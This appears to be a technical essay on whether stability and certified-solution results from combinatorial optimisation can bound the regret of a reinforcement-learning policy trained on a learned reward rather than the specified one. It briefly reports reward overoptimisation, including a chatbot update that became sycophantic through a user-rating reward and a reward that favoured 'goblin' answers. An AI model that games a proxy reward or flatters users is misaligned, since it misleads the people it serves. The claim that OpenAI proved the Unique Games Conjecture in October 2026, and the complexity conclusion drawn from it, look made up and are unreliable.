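# Can perturbation-stability certificates show that a policy trained on a learned reward is close to optimal for the specified reward?

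## Learned rewards, specified rewards and regret

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act so as to maximise a numerical reward. Its designers have to supply that reward. Van Roy (2025) points out in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* that this is easy in chess, where the reward can be 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for everything else. Nobody knows how to write down such a rule for a good summary or a helpful answer, so developers usually fit a reward to human judgements and train on that. This leaves two reward functions. The *specified reward*, R*, is the one by which the designers want to judge the system. The *learned reward*, R̂, is the approximation that the training maximises.

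Combinatorial optimisation studies how to pick the best item from a finite but very large collection, such as all routes through a road network. It includes a theory of solutions that stay best, or nearly best, when the numbers in the problem change. If the specified reward R* is a changed version of the learned reward R̂, that theory might yield a proof that a system trained on R̂ also does well on R*.

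Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe an early case in detail. Their team at OpenAI wanted a language model to summarise posts from the website Reddit as well as possible, by the researchers' own judgement. That judgement is the specified reward. The researchers could not compare enough summaries themselves, so they hired labellers, and collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. To these they fitted a reward model, a neural network that takes a post x and a summary y and gives a score R̂(x, y). The fit makes differences in score predict the labellers' choices:

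Pr(labeller prefers y₁ to y₀) = σ(R̂(x, y₁) − R̂(x, y₀)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The team then trained a language model to write summaries with high scores.

That model's score cannot show how good it is by the researchers' standard, because training pushed the score up. Errors arise because the labellers did not always agree with the researchers and because the reward model copies the labellers imperfectly. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the standard is itself slightly inconsistent. When labellers improved a summary by an edit that also shortened it, the larger reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for humans. Stiennon and colleagues also trained a range of models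 against an earlier reward model, with increasing amounts of optimisation. Light optimisation gave better summaries, but labellers judged the summaries worse as optimisation continued, until the score was anti-correlated with human preference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *overoptimisation* as the regime in which a higher proxy reward means a strictly lower true reward.

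Developers still work this way. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia collected 40,476 comparisons between pairs of answers. Their best reward models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model tells better answers from worse ones. The team then trained language models with these reward models. The test scores are averages over answers chosen beforehand, but a policy trained on the reward drifts towards the answers that the reward model scores highest, which may be rare or absent in the tests.

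Deployed systems have gone wrong in this way. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a likely contributor. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, as had a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case, in which models came to mention goblins often in their answers. In 76.2% of the datasets in an internal audit, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem.

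The *reward error* is the function Δ = R* − R̂, which has a value for every possible output. It was negative on the goblin answers, where the learned reward was higher than the specified reward.

### Policies as points in a polytope

The standard model of a task in reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions (both finite here), a distribution μ over starting states, and probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s, a) gives a number for each action in each state. A *policy* π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state; a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state.

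Rewards further off usually count for less. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, and the *return* of a policy is the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

In the summarisation work, the state is the post plus the words written so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the policy receives a reward only for the finished summary. With γ = 1, the total reward is still finite because every summary ends.

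The *regret* of a policy is the highest return that any policy could achieve under R*, minus this policy's return under R*. A policy can have high regret without overoptimisation, because its return under R* can rise throughout training and still end far below the highest achievable.

Return looks like a complicated function of the policy, since an action now affects every later state. A change of variables makes it simple. The *occupancy measure* of a policy, as Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define it, is the vector

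η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Collect the terms of the return by state and action instead of by time, and it becomes

return = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a) = Σₛ,ₐ η(s, a) R(s, a) = η·R.

The return is the inner product of two vectors, one of which depends only on the policy and the other only on the reward. The entries of η add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) for every policy. (Some authors multiply η by 1 − γ so that the entries add up to 1.)

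Not every vector is the occupancy measure of some policy. The entries must be non-negative, and the visits must balance. For every state s,

Σₐ η(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) η(s′, a′).

The left side is the discounted number of visits to s, and the right side is the starts in s plus the arrivals from elsewhere. These conditions are all linear, so the set of occupancy measures, Ω, is a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that any point of Ω can be turned back into a policy by dividing η(s, a) by the sum of the entries for state s, which gives π(a | s). In a state that the policy never visits, any action can be chosen without affecting the return.

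Finding the best policy for R therefore means maximising the linear function η·R over Ω, which is a linear program. Karwowski and colleagues show that Ω is the convex hull of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, so some deterministic policy always attains the maximum. If more than one occupancy measure is optimal, the optimal ones form a whole face of the polytope. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) uses this picture for fixed-length tasks whose losses change between episodes.

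Finding the best deterministic policy is like finding the shortest route between two towns. Each route can be written as a vector with one entry per road, 1 if the route uses the road and 0 if not. The length of the route is the inner product of this vector with the vector of road lengths, so the shortest route is the one with the smallest inner product in a finite list. Similarly, each deterministic policy has a vector η, and the best policy is the one whose η has the largest inner product with R. With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies to compare. Sometimes the two problems are identical. In an example Jamieson uses in a University of Washington course, the states are locations, the actions are compass directions, and the only reward is 1 at the goal. Discounting favours early arrival, so the optimal policy follows the shortest path.

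Theorems about perturbed combinatorial problems can apply to policies because of this common form. Those whose proofs use only linearity carry over unchanged, but those that require vectors of zeros and ones may not, because the entries of η can be any non-negative numbers that satisfy the balance conditions.

### A bound from the largest reward error

Suppose that a policy with occupancy measure η is optimal for R̂. Take any other policy, with occupancy measure η′, and ask how much better it does under R*. Since R* = R̂ + Δ,

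(η′ − η)·R* = (η′ − η)·R̂ + (η′ − η)·Δ.

The first term on the right is at most zero, because η is optimal for R̂. Hence

regret ≤ max over η′ in Ω of (η′ − η)·Δ.

Only the reward error remains, weighted by the difference between what the two policies do. (If training stops short of the optimum, so that the policy's return under R̂ is δ below the best possible, add δ to the right-hand side.)

Suppose further that no single reward is wrong by more than ε. The entries of η′ are non-negative and add up to 1/(1 − γ), so η′·Δ is at most ε/(1 − γ), and −η·Δ is at most the same amount. Together,

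regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

This is a familiar inequality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, study the error that comes from planning with an approximate model of a task. When only the rewards are wrong, their result bounds the error in any fixed policy's return by ε/(1 − γ). They also show that the policy that is optimal in the approximate model loses at most twice the fixed-policy error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly uses the largest difference between two rewards to bound the difference in returns, and then uses that to bound regret. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, give an earlier, related bound for errors in estimates of future return rather than in the reward.

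The bound is tight. In a task with one state and two actions that have equal learned rewards, the policy that always takes the first action is optimal for R̂. If the specified reward is ε lower than the learned reward for the first action and ε higher for the second, the policy's regret is exactly 2ε/(1 − γ).

On most tasks, though, the bound is far above any regret that could occur. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 and let γ = 0.99. Returns then lie between 0 and 100, because their general range is 0 to 1/(1 − γ) (Zurek and Chen, 2024, *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*). With ε = 0.05, the bound is 10. Suppose the task begins with a choice between going left, for a learned reward of 0.8, and going right, for 0.5. Both lead immediately to the same state, where the agent has no more choices and collects a learned reward of 0.6 per step forever. The occupancy measures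 are (1, 0, 99) for left and (0, 1, 99) for right. They differ only in the first choice, so (η′ − η)·Δ is at most 0.1, a hundredth of the bound. The regret is in fact zero, because going left leads by 0.3 under R̂ and errors of 0.05 on each side can reduce that lead by at most 0.1. The derivation dropped this lead when it replaced the first term with zero.

The bound is less useful for summaries. The reward comes once per summary, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) becomes 1 and the bound is 2ε. Suppose every score is right to within 1, on the scale where a difference of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1. The bound is then 2, and a gap of 2 on some post would mean that humans would prefer the best summary to the model's 88% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues report that humans preferred the summaries of their smaller trained model to the human-written references 61% of the time, which would be a lead of about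 0.45 if all posts were alike. To reduce the bound even to 0.45, the score for every possible summary of every post would have to be right to within about 0.22, including summaries that no labeller ever saw. Accuracy on test pairs cannot guarantee this, because it measures how often the ranking is right, and a single bizarre summary with a greatly inflated score would hardly change it.

The largest error can also be huge even when the learned reward ranks all outputs correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant of any size. When labellers compare two summaries of the same post, their comparisons leave open a separate constant for every post, and none of these constants affects which summary is best. *STARC* (2023) avoids the problem with a family of distances between rewards that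 are zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. These distances give both lower and upper bounds on worst-case regret, so a large distance means that high regret is possible. Someone who does not know R* must still assume a value for the distance.

A small error in the reward can be ruinous. Van Roy gives an example with three states: a common state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1, and a goal with reward M, which the agent can reach only through the intermediate state. A designer who values progress towards the goal mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of M/20. With M = 20, the error is 2, about a tenth of the range from −1 to 20. If the common state is slow enough to leave, the policy that maximises the mistaken reward stays in the intermediate state for ever and earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. At the fork, an error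 of a tenth of the range would have changed nothing. Van Roy explains the failure geometrically, using long-run shares of time instead of discounted visits. The feasible region is so flat that the true reward is almost perpendicular to one of its edges, so rotating the reward slightly makes the corner at the far end of that edge optimal.

### What a certificate would add

The fork and the three-state task differ in how far the reward can move before another corner of the polytope becomes optimal. Anyone with R̂ and the transition probabilities can in principle compute this distance, which depends on the specific problem rather than only on ε and γ, as 2ε/(1 − γ) does.

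A certificate is a proof of this kind that others can check. It starts from R̂, the transition probabilities, a policy with occupancy measure η, and an *error set* E, the collection of reward errors that its author is prepared to allow for. It establishes a number B such that

(η′ − η)·(R̂ + Δ) ≤ B for every η′ in Ω and every Δ in E.

The smallest B for which this is true is the *worst-case regret*. If it is zero, the policy is optimal for every specified reward that the error set allows. At the fork, with errors of up to 0.05, the certificate consists only of the inequality 0.8 − 0.05 > 0.5 + 0.05. In combinatorial optimisation, a problem is *stable* when its unique best solution stays the unique best under every allowed change, and the fork is stable in this sense. For a larger task, the proof has to cover all policies without listing them.

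OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-4o covered only the behaviour that someone had thought to sample, whereas a certificate covers every policy, including those no one has tried, and checking it does not require knowing R*. But the certificate proves only that the regret is at most B if the true reward error lies in E. The calculation does not test that condition, which is one of several premises that need support from elsewhere. If the learned reward for going left had been too high by 0.4, the certificate's arithmetic at the fork would still be correct, but the right-hand road would be the better one.

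## When an optimal solution survives changes to the objective

At the fork, a single inequality determines whether the best policy stays the best despite errors in the reward. When there are more solutions and they partly overlap, we have to make more comparisons. For example, suppose four items have weights 6, 4, 3 and 5. Plan A uses items 1 and 2, for a total of 10. Plan B uses items 1 and 3, for a total of 9, and plan C uses only item 4, for a total of 5. Plan A is the best because it is the heaviest. If the weights are only estimates, how wrong can they be before A stops being the best plan?

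The computer scientists Bilu and Linial (2009), in *Are stable instances easy?*, gave this question its standard form. Choose a number ρ ≥ 1, the *perturbation factor*, and let each weight grow by its own factor anywhere between 1 and ρ. A problem is *ρ-stable* if its best solution remains the unique best one for every choice of these factors. The property goes by the names *Bilu–Linial stability* and *perturbation resilience*. (Most papers write γ for the factor, but γ is already the discount factor.)

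Bilu and Linial describe the definition as a game between two players, Measure and Noise. Measure picks a plan. Noise then raises weights within the allowed range, picks a different plan and tries to make it overtake Measure's. Measure should obviously pick A. If Noise picks B, raising item 1 is pointless because both plans use it, and raising item 2 helps only A. So Noise raises item 3 as far as possible, and A survives if

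6 + 4 > 6 + 3ρ, that is, 4 > 3ρ.

If Noise picks C, A survives if 10 > 5ρ. The example is therefore stable for every factor below 4/3, and at 4/3 plans A and B tie. In general, the best solution S survives a rival T exactly when

w(S∖T) > ρ · w(T∖S),

where w(S∖T) is the total weight of the items that S uses and T does not. The shared items cancel. Someone who overlooked this and compared whole totals would require 10 > 9ρ and conclude that A is safe only for factors below 10/9. The 99 shared visits at the fork cancelled in the same way.

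Equivalently, A's lead must be large relative to the total weight of the items that only one of the two plans uses. A leads B by 1, and these items weigh 4 + 3 = 7, so the relative lead α is 1/7. Bilu and Linial show that a relative lead of α corresponds to a factor of (1 + α)/(1 − α), which is again 4/3 here.

Multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change which plan is optimal. Letting weights be too high as well as too low, by factors between 1/κ and κ, is therefore equivalent to allowing factors between 1 and κ². Plan A stays optimal as long as κ is below √(4/3), or about 1.15.

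### Additive, random and tolerable errors

The bound 2ε/(1 − γ) assumes additive errors of up to ε in either direction. In the example, the worst case against B is that item 2 falls to 4 − ε and item 3 rises to 3 + ε, so A still beats B if ε < 0.5. A still beats C if 10 − 2ε > 5 + ε, or ε < 5/3. A therefore remains optimal against both if ε < 0.5. In operations research, the *stability radius* is the size of the smallest change that makes some other solution at least as good as the current best. Here the additive radius is 0.5, and the corresponding limit for multiplicative changes is a factor of 4/3. For each rival, the additive limit is the lead divided by the number of items that only one of the two solutions uses, and the radius is the smallest of these limits.

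The choice between the two kinds of error matters for rewards because a multiplicative change never alters a sign and leaves zero at zero. If the learned reward of an output is 0 and the specified reward is −5, no factor accounts for the difference. A decision can also be stable under multiplicative changes but fragile under small additive ones. If we add a fifth item of weight 0.01 and a plan D that uses items 1, 2 and 5, D beats A for every factor because D includes every item that A uses, but an additive error of 0.01 removes the lead. Bilu and Linial give a similar example with two networks joined by a single link, and conclude that stability alone may not capture what they mean by a solution that stands out.

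Both definitions allow the errors to be as unfavourable as possible. *Smoothed analysis* uses random errors instead. Spielman and Teng devised it to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, is fast in practice although contrived inputs make it extremely slow. In the version described in Roughgarden's (2018) survey *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, an adversary picks any linear program, and independent normal noise with standard deviation σ is added to the numbers in its constraints. The simplex method's expected running time is then polynomial in the size of the program and 1/σ. The noise breaks up awkward inputs, and the best solution does not have to stay the same. Bilu and Linial also point out that the hard inputs in smoothed analysis are isolated, so a small random change almost always leads away from them. Stable inputs, by contrast, are themselves rare,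 and in reasonable random models the chance of drawing one is zero or tends to zero as the problem grows.

Random errors are less of a threat to plan A than worst-case errors. If each weight is off by an independent amount drawn uniformly between −0.75 and 0.75, B overtakes A only one time in 18, whereas in the worst case errors of 0.5 are enough to end A's lead. A guarantee for independent errors is useful only if the errors are independent, and the errors behind OpenAI's goblins recurred across most of the audited datasets.

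Stability is also all or nothing. The example fails the definition at a factor of 1.5, even though only plan B can overtake A. *Bilu–Linial Stable Instances of Max Cut and Minimum Multiway Cut* (Makarychev, Makarychev and Vijayaraghavan, 2013) introduced *weak stability* for such cases. Given a set N of solutions that includes the original optimum, the problem is weakly stable for ρ and N if the original optimum beats every solution outside N under every allowed perturbation. With N = {A, B}, only the comparison with C matters, so the example is weakly stable for every factor below 2.

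Under any such perturbation, the best plan is A or B. If it is B, keeping A loses value. For example, with a factor just below 2, item 3 can weigh almost 6, and A is then worth almost 2 less than B. Weak stability guarantees that the new optimum is in N, but a bound on regret also requires a limit on how much the values of N's members can differ.

### Why the problems that matter might be stable

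Bilu and Linial were motivated by clustering and used *Max Cut* as their test case. The task in Max Cut is to split the vertices of a network with weighted links into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest possible total weight. Roughgarden illustrates it with pictures of cats and dogs, where the weight of a link measures how different two pictures look. The best split should put the cats on one side and the dogs on the other. There are many reasonable measures of difference, and ideally the same split would be best under all of them.

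Measurement error gives a second reason. Angelidakis (2018), in *Shortest path queries, graph partitioning and covering problems*, notes that the numbers in real problems usually come from noisy measurements, and that the objective is often only a proxy for finding a true underlying grouping. If a small change in the numbers led to a different grouping, finding the exact optimum would be of little use. Ben-David and Reyzin (2011), in *Data Stability in Clustering*, report a blunter argument that when small changes in the distances change the best clustering, the objective may have been wrong to begin with.

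This argument is about which problems are worth solving, and it seems fairly convincing for clustering. It applies poorly to learned rewards. An analyst who finds that a clustering is unstable can discard it or try another objective, but a policy trained on R̂ maximises the fitted reward whether or not it is stable, unless the developers check first. The argument gives developers a reason to want stability, but it isn't evidence that a learned reward will be stable.

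### What becomes easy when a problem is stable

Max Cut is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every instance in time polynomial in the size of the input would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, and most researchers think this impossible. Stable instances can be much easier. If an instance is stable for a factor of at least d, the heaviest link at any vertex with d links must run between the two groups. If that link, of weight h, stayed within one group, moving the vertex to the other group would gain at least h and lose at most (d − 1)h, because each of the other links weighs at most h. Multiplying the weights of the gained links by d would raise the gain to at least dh, so the move would improve the cut, which contradicts stability.

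Bilu and Linial's algorithm applies this reasoning to larger and larger sets of vertices whose relative positions are already settled. It solves every instance with n vertices and at most Δ links per vertex that is stable for a factor above √(Δn). For a million vertices with 100 links each, the factor must exceed 10,000, which no real data set will satisfy. Bilu, Daniely, Linial and Saks later lowered the required factor to a constant times √n. Makarychev and colleagues then used a different method to reduce it to a constant times √(log n) · log log n.

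Their method gives each vertex a unit vector in a space of many dimensions, instead of a group, and maximises

¼ Σ w(u, v) ‖u − v‖²

over all links, subject to some further conditions on the distances between the vectors. Opposite vectors contribute the full weight of the link, and equal vectors contribute nothing. An ordinary split is the special case in which every vector is either e or −e for some fixed e. Computers can solve this relaxed problem, a semidefinite program, efficiently. If the solution happens to be an ordinary split, no other split can be better, because the program searched a larger set that includes them all. Makarychev and colleagues prove that this always happens when the instance is stable enough. From a solution with vectors in other directions, they construct an allowed perturbation under which some other split does at least as well as the best one, and stability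 rules that out.

Chang, Naor and Ren (2024) removed the log log n factor in *Random zero sets with local growth guarantees*. They show that a constant times √(log n) is enough for this program, and that with a smaller constant the program fails on some stable instances. For a million vertices, √(log n) is about 3.7, though the theorem does not give the constant that multiplies it.

If the vectors do not line up, the user also knows that the method has failed because the instance was not stable enough. Makarychev and colleagues call such an algorithm *robust*. It returns the optimum on a ρ-stable instance, and on any other instance it returns either an optimum or a proof that the instance is not ρ-stable. Earlier algorithms for stable Max Cut could return a poor split without warning.

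Makarychev and colleagues also showed that a robust algorithm that worked for much smaller stability factors would give a better approximation algorithm for Sparsest Cut, a related problem. In 2013, the evidence that no fast algorithm can approximate Sparsest Cut to within any constant factor rested on the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI published a proof of that conjecture, with a computer-checked certificate, in October 2026 (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). So unless P = NP, no fast robust algorithm solves stable Max Cut for any constant stability factor.

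Other problems need much less stability. In Minimum Multiway Cut, k of the vertices are terminals, and the task is to remove the lightest set of links that leaves no two terminals connected. Makarychev and colleagues solved it with a linear program for a stability factor of 4. Angelidakis's thesis lowers the factor to 2 − 2/k, which is 4/3 for three terminals and approaches 2 as k grows. It also gives instances with stability factors just below 4/(3 + 1/(k − 1)), or 8/7 for three terminals, on which the linear program fails. Another method might do better, since these instances limit only the linear program.

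Centre-based clustering divides points into k clusters, each with a centre, so that the points are close to their centres. Earlier work lowered the required stability factor from 3 to 1 + √2, and *Metric Perturbation Resilience* (Makarychev and Makarychev, 2016) lowered it to 2. In a 2-stable instance, every point is more than twice as far from any other centre as from its own. By the triangle inequality, it is then closer to its own centre than to any point in another cluster. Repeatedly joining the closest points that are not yet connected therefore builds a tree in which each cluster is a connected piece, and dynamic programming finds the k − 1 links to cut. For k-center, the version that minimises the largest distance to a centre, 2 is the exact threshold, because Balcan, Haghtalab and White proved that no fast algorithm works for any smaller factor unless NP = RP, which would mean that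 every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

There is no general rule for how much stability is enough. Makarychev and colleagues show that for Max Cut with three or more groups instead of two, no stability factor is large enough to help unless NP = RP. By contrast, *Exact Sum-of-Radii Clustering under Any Constant Stability* (Ravichandran and Reyzin, 2026) gives an algorithm that minimizes the sum of the cluster radii for every fixed factor ρ above 1. Its running time is n to a power of order (ρ − 1)⁻⁵, which is of order 100,000 at ρ = 1.1, so the result is purely theoretical. With diameters in place of radii, the problem stays hard for every factor between 1 and 2.

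### Checking whether a problem is stable

All these theorems assume stability and use it to find the optimum. With a learned reward, training may already have found a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for R̂, but we don't know whether the problem is stable. A robust algorithm does not settle this, because it may return the correct optimum of an unstable instance. If it is run on the four items with ρ = 1.5 and returns A, its answer is correct even though the example is not 1.5-stable. The output proves that A is best for the given weights, but not that A stays best if the weights change.

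For problems like the four-item example, stability can be checked directly. The same perturbation is the worst case for S against every rival. It multiplies the weights of all items outside S by ρ and leaves those in S unchanged. Items that neither S nor the rival uses don't affect their comparison, so S is stable exactly when it is still the unique best solution under this perturbed objective. In the example, the weights become 6, 4, 3ρ and 5ρ, the totals become 10, 6 + 3ρ and 5ρ, and B ties with S at ρ = 4/3. For additive errors, the perturbation subtracts ε from each item in S and adds ε to each of the others. Checking one value of ρ or ε takes one more optimisation, and a few repetitions locate the radius to any desired precision. This is quick for shortest routes, where the perturbation lengthens the roads on the chosen route instead.

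The shortcut works only for vectors of zeros and ones. An alternative to S can only drop items in S or add items outside it, so the direction of change in each weight that hurts S is the same for every alternative. Occupancy measures lack this property because one alternative policy may take an action more often than the original policy, while another may take it less often.

For hard problems, checking stability can also be hard. Ravichandran and Reyzin prove that, in sum-of-radii clustering, verifying that a given partition is stable is coNP-complete for every fixed rational factor above 1. An unstable partition always has a short proof of instability, consisting of one perturbation and another partition that does at least as well under it, but short certificates of stability do not exist in general unless NP = coNP, which few researchers believe. Yet for the same problem and the same factor,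 the optimum of a stable instance can be found in polynomial time.

Checking small changes to the solution is much easier, but it is not enough to establish stability. In a ρ-stable instance of Max Cut, the links from each vertex to the other group outweigh its links within its own group by more than a factor of ρ. Bilu and Linial call this *local stability*. A single vertex that violates this condition proves that the instance is not ρ-stable, but we can conclude little if every vertex satisfies it, because Max Cut remains NP-hard even on locally stable instances.

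### Are real problems stable enough?

A clustering problem is stable to a factor of 2 if doubling any of its distances leaves the optimal clusters unchanged. Ben-David and Reyzin argue that stability assumptions this strong leave little room between intractable problems and trivial ones. They show that k-median clustering, which minimises the sum of the distances to the centres, is NP-hard even when each point is almost twice as far from other centres as from its own. This property, which the algorithms rely on, is somewhat weaker than stability itself. Once the factor exceeds 2 + √3, or about 3.7, every point is closer to all the members of its own cluster than to any point outside it, so choosing any one point from each cluster as its centre gives the right clusters. The problem also remains NP-hard under the corresponding additive property, for every margin below 1/2 when all distances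 are scaled to at most 1.

A single point almost halfway between two centres makes a clustering instance unstable for any factor much above 1, however clear the rest of the data is, and a large data set will usually contain such a point. Similarly, many of the summaries a language model could write of a Reddit post differ by one word and have almost the same score, so the top summary has almost no stability radius. This is usually harmless, because the nearly tied summaries are about equally good.

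Weak stability is the natural reply, since it ignores changes among solutions close to the optimum. Makarychev and colleagues consider it the more realistic assumption. Their algorithms for weakly stable instances need the same factors as before and do not need to be given the set N, but they are not robust. The relaxation sometimes has drawbacks. In clustering, Balcan and Liang allowed perturbations to change the best clustering slightly, and *The Computational Complexity of Almost Stable Clustering with Penalties* (2025) describes their result for k-median as an approximation scheme that requires a factor above 2 + √3. Ben-David and Reyzin called for empirical studies of how well real data meet such assumptions, and researchers have since measured this on image-labelling problems.

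Roughgarden offers a different defence, which is that the algorithms run on any input and only the proofs assume stability, so the algorithms may well work on many instances that the proofs do not cover. This is a good reason to use the algorithms, but it does not help a developer with a learned reward, who needs the stability itself. The developer could instead assume nothing about the problem and look for a *certified solution*, one that comes with a single perturbed objective for which it is exactly optimal.

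## Solutions certified as optimal for one perturbed objective

Plan B in the four-item example is a certified solution. It is worth 9 and plan A is worth 10, but if item 3's weight were 4 instead of 3, the two plans would tie and B would be optimal. That change multiplies one weight by 4/3 and leaves the others unchanged.

Makarychev and Makarychev (2020) introduced the general definition in *Certified Algorithms*. A *ρ-certified solution* is a solution paired with a perturbed problem for which it is optimal, possibly in a tie. Each weight in the perturbed problem must be between 1 and ρ times the original. A *ρ-certified algorithm* finds such a pair for every input. Plan B is therefore 4/3-certified. Plan C is 2-certified, because item 4 would have to weigh 10 instead of 5 for C to tie with A.

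The word "certified" can mislead here because a certified solution only has to be optimal under at least one allowed perturbation, while a stable solution is optimal under every one. B is not stable for any factor, since A already beats it at the original weights. In Bilu and Linial's game, the player called Noise chooses the perturbation, but in a certificate, whoever is defending the solution chooses it.

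The defender's best choice is to multiply the weights of all the items in the solution S by ρ and leave the rest unchanged. S is then ρ-certified exactly when

ρ · w(S∖T) ≥ w(T∖S) for every rival T.

*Bilu-Linial Stability, Certified Algorithms and the Independent Set Problem* (Angelidakis, Awasthi and colleagues, 2018) states this test for Independent Set, the problem of choosing the heaviest set of vertices in a network, no two of which are linked. The test applies equally to other problems of choosing items. For B against A, it becomes 3ρ ≥ 4. In the test for stability, ρ is on the other side of the inequality.

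A certified algorithm changes the problem and solves the changed version exactly, whereas an approximation algorithm may return a suboptimal solution to the original problem. *Answering Related Questions* (Bonnet, 2025) draws this contrast for a broader class of methods. The certified algorithm chooses the change, which need not be small, rather than having it made at random as in smoothed analysis.

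### What the certificate proves about the original problem

Let w be the original weights and w′ the perturbed ones. Let S be the certified solution and T any other solution. Then

w(S) ≥ w′(S)/ρ ≥ w′(T)/ρ ≥ w(T)/ρ.

The first step holds because no weight grew by more than a factor of ρ, the second because S is optimal for w′, and the third because no weight shrank. If T is the best solution for w, then S is worth at least 1/ρ of the optimum. For plan C, the guarantee is 10/2 = 5, which is what C is worth. For plan B, the guarantee is 7.5, and B is worth 9.

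Many problems have a complementary objective, which is to minimise the weight that a solution leaves out. The complement of Max Cut is Min Uncut, where the links that stay inside a group should weigh as little as possible. Both objectives have the same best solution. Write L(S) for the weight that S leaves out under w, and L′(S) for the same quantity under w′. Then

L(S) ≤ L′(S) ≤ L′(T) ≤ ρ · L(T).

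The first step holds because no weight shrank. The second holds because S has the largest weight under w′ and so leaves out the least, and the third because no weight grew by more than a factor of ρ. In the example, A leaves out 8, B 9 and C 13, all within the guaranteed factors.

The second guarantee can be much stronger than the first. Suppose the items weigh 100 in total and the best solution leaves out a weight of only 1. An ordinary 2-approximation algorithm may return a solution worth 49.5. A 2-certified solution leaves out at most 2, so it is worth at least 98.

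Makarychev and Makarychev also use certificates to enforce rules that a solution must obey. They give each rule a weight of ρ + 1 times the total weight W of all the ordinary items. After a perturbation, the ordinary items together weigh at most ρW, so a solution that breaks a rule cannot be optimal if some solution obeys them all. An ordinary approximation algorithm could break one of two such rules and still be within a factor of about 2 of the optimum.

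If the original problem is ρ-stable, a ρ-certified solution is exactly optimal, because the original optimum is then the only optimum for w′. If the problem is only weakly stable, S must lie in the set N for the same reason. A user of a certified algorithm doesn't need to know which case applies. The output is within a factor of ρ of the best in any case, and it is exactly right if the problem happens to be stable.

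A solution can be within a factor of ρ of the best without being ρ-certified. Suppose another plan uses only item 1, for a total of 6. It is within a factor of 10/6 of the best, but no perturbation makes it optimal, because plan A uses both item 1 and item 2. A certificate therefore rules out plans that leave out an item they could have added, which a value guarantee alone would allow.

The test for certification also gives a direct bound on regret. The lead of a rival T over S is w(T∖S) − w(S∖T), so

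w(T) − w(S) ≤ (ρ − 1) · w(S∖T).

For B compared with A, the right-hand side is (1/3) · 3 = 1, which equals B's regret. The bound depends only on where the two plans differ.

### When the weights themselves are learned

Makarychev and Makarychev take the weights as given. The following derivation is not theirs, but it only adds one more comparison to their theorem. Let ŵ be the learned weights and w* the specified ones. Suppose that S is ρ₁-certified for the learned weights, and that each specified weight is between 1 and ρ₂ times the learned one. For any rival T,

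w*(S) ≥ ŵ(S) ≥ ŵ(T)/ρ₁ ≥ w*(T)/(ρ₁ρ₂).

The first step holds because each specified weight is at least the learned one, the second is the theorem, and the third holds because each specified weight is at most ρ₂ times the learned one. S is therefore within a factor of ρ₁ρ₂ of the best solution for the specified weights.

If the learned weights can be wrong by a factor of ρ₂ in either direction, the first step also loses a factor of ρ₂, and the overall factor is ρ₁ρ₂². If the solution is exactly optimal for the learned weights, ρ₁ is 1. Errors of up to a factor of 1.1 in either direction then give an overall factor of 1.21, so the solution is worth at least 1/1.21, or about 83%, of the best possible.

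In general these factors can't be improved. If two plans have one item each, with learned weights 1 and ρ₁, the first plan is ρ₁-certified. If the first item is really worth 1 and the second ρ₁ρ₂, the second plan is better by the full factor of ρ₁ρ₂. When plans overlap, the bound often overstates the loss. For example, if B is the output and ρ₂ is 1.2, the bound is 4/3 · 1.2 = 1.6, but the worst case is a factor of 1.2. It occurs when only item 2 is undervalued, at 4 instead of 4.8, so that A is worth 10.8 and B is worth 9.

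The regret bound does better in this case. Applied to the items that the plans do not share, the same argument gives

w*(T∖S) ≤ ρ₂ · ŵ(T∖S) ≤ ρ₁ρ₂ · ŵ(S∖T) ≤ ρ₁ρ₂ · w*(S∖T),

so S is ρ₁ρ₂-certified for the specified weights as well. The regret of B is then at most (1.6 − 1) · 3 = 1.8, which is exactly 10.8 − 9.

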